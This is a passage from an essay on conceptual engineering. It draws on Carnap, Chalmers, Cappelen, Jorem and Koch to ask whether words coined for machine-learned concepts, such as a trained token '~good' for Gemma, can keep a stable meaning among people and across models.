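This is encouraging for naming machine concepts, because people are talking more about AI. But Ryskina and colleagues counted only words that had already caught on, so their method can't show how many words coined for similar gaps failed, or how many gaps stayed empty. A sparse region in a space of word meanings is also not the same as a concept that people have but can't express.

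### Whether anyone controls a meaning

Philosophers discuss a closely related problem under the name "conceptual engineering", the deliberate design or improvement of concepts. Rudolf Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) gave an early model, which he called explication, in which scientists replace a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. For example, zoologists replaced the everyday idea of a fish, which once included whales, with a narrower one that excludes them.

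Carnap gave four requirements for the new concept. It should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, have exact rules of use, and be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many general laws or theorems. It should also be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Machine concepts fit this model awkwardly, because a vector in AlphaZero is exact but has no everyday concept to resemble. Similarity would have to mean that people apply the new word to the cases the machine's concept covers. Fruitfulness is easier to carry over, since a chess concept should help players find good moves in positions they haven't studied. The requirements can conflict, because a simple definition that players could learn might match AlphaZero's choices less closely than a complicated one.

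In *What Is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* (2020), David Chalmers distinguishes making a new concept from repairing an old one. The philosopher Miranda Fricker's "epistemic injustice", wrong done to someone as a person who knows things, is a new concept, while a proposal to change what people mean by "woman" or "belief" is a repair. Someone repairing a concept has to overcome established habits of using the word, which someone making a new concept can avoid by also coining a new word.

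Most proposals to name machine concepts introduce new words, but some reuse old words with new meanings. Hewitt and colleagues write "sentiment" with a small M, so readers have to remember how it differs from the ordinary word. The same is true of *~good*, the word trained on Gemma's own ratings. Readers will probably think of "good", though the embedding also captures Gemma's dislike of answers that dispute the question.

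Herman Cappelen's *Fixing Language* (2018) raises the strongest doubts about planning. Cappelen starts from externalism, the kind of view Kripke and Putnam held, in which a word's meaning depends partly on its history, the world and experts. Nobody controls all of these or knows in detail how they combine. He concludes that people have very little control over changes in meaning and can't reliably predict them, though he thinks they should keep trying.

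A new word seems to escape part of this argument because its coiner introduces it, but the coiner's control may not last. The philosopher Gareth Evans used the example of "Madagascar", which originally named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood the name and applied it to the island, and others followed him, though nobody decided to change the meaning. Something similar happened to "entropy", even though it had an exact formula.

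Sigurd Jorem replies in *Conceptual Engineering and the Implementation Problem* (2021) that this matters less if the aim is not to change a public language. What a speaker means by a word, called speaker meaning, can differ from the word's standard meaning and still be understood. A coach can give "quiet move" a special sense for one day's training by telling the team what it will mean.

Max Deutsch has argued that conceptual engineers must choose between announcing a special sense for a word, which is trivial, and changing its standard meaning, which is impossible. Steffen Koch's *There Is No Dilemma for Conceptual Engineering* (2021) argues for a middle option, changing what a limited group means by a word, which it holds to be both worthwhile and possible. Koch has also argued that a group can gradually change even the standard meaning if its members consistently apply the word in a new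 way, although no individual can do so at will.

A new word for a machine concept may need only a small group of users at first. The terms Faraday and Gibbs needed had to work among chemists and physicists before anyone else used them, and a few dozen grandmasters could benefit from a word the public never learned. To apply a word consistently, though, even a small group needs shared examples and a way for members to correct each other, which the participants in the chess study didn't have. A small group is not enough if the word is meant to warn the public about how a system behaves.

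### One word for a model and for people

Cappelen's doubts apply differently to a word trained into a language model. A researcher can retrain the word until it has the intended effect, as far as training allows. As long as that model is frozen, the word's embedding stays the same, and the usual outside influences, such as experts or careless users, can't change how the model responds to it.

The coiner can't set what people mean by the word in the same way, because people never see the embedding. They learn the word from its spelling, the researchers' description and the answers it produces, and they may then use it in articles and conversations where they can't check their usage against a model. If enough people started using *~good* for any answer they liked, it would come to mean that to them, while Gemma would respond to it as before.

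One way to prevent this would be to treat the model as the expert, in Putnam's sense. People who disagreed about whether an answer was *~good* could ask the model that first learned the word. Scientists once defined the metre in a similar way, by the length of a metal bar kept near Paris. This works only while people have access to the standard. It would be practical for an open model such as Gemma, but companies often retire models, and the embedding can't simply be moved to a new model because each model has its own embeddings.

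Researchers would have to train the word again for each new model and check that it had the same effect as before. If the new model's concept of a good answer differed from the old model's, they would also have to decide which concept *~good* refers to.

If the word became popular, it would also appear in the ordinary training text of later models. They would learn its meaning from how people use it, including people who misunderstood it. The researcher would then lose control of its meaning for those models too, unless someone trained them to use the original sense.
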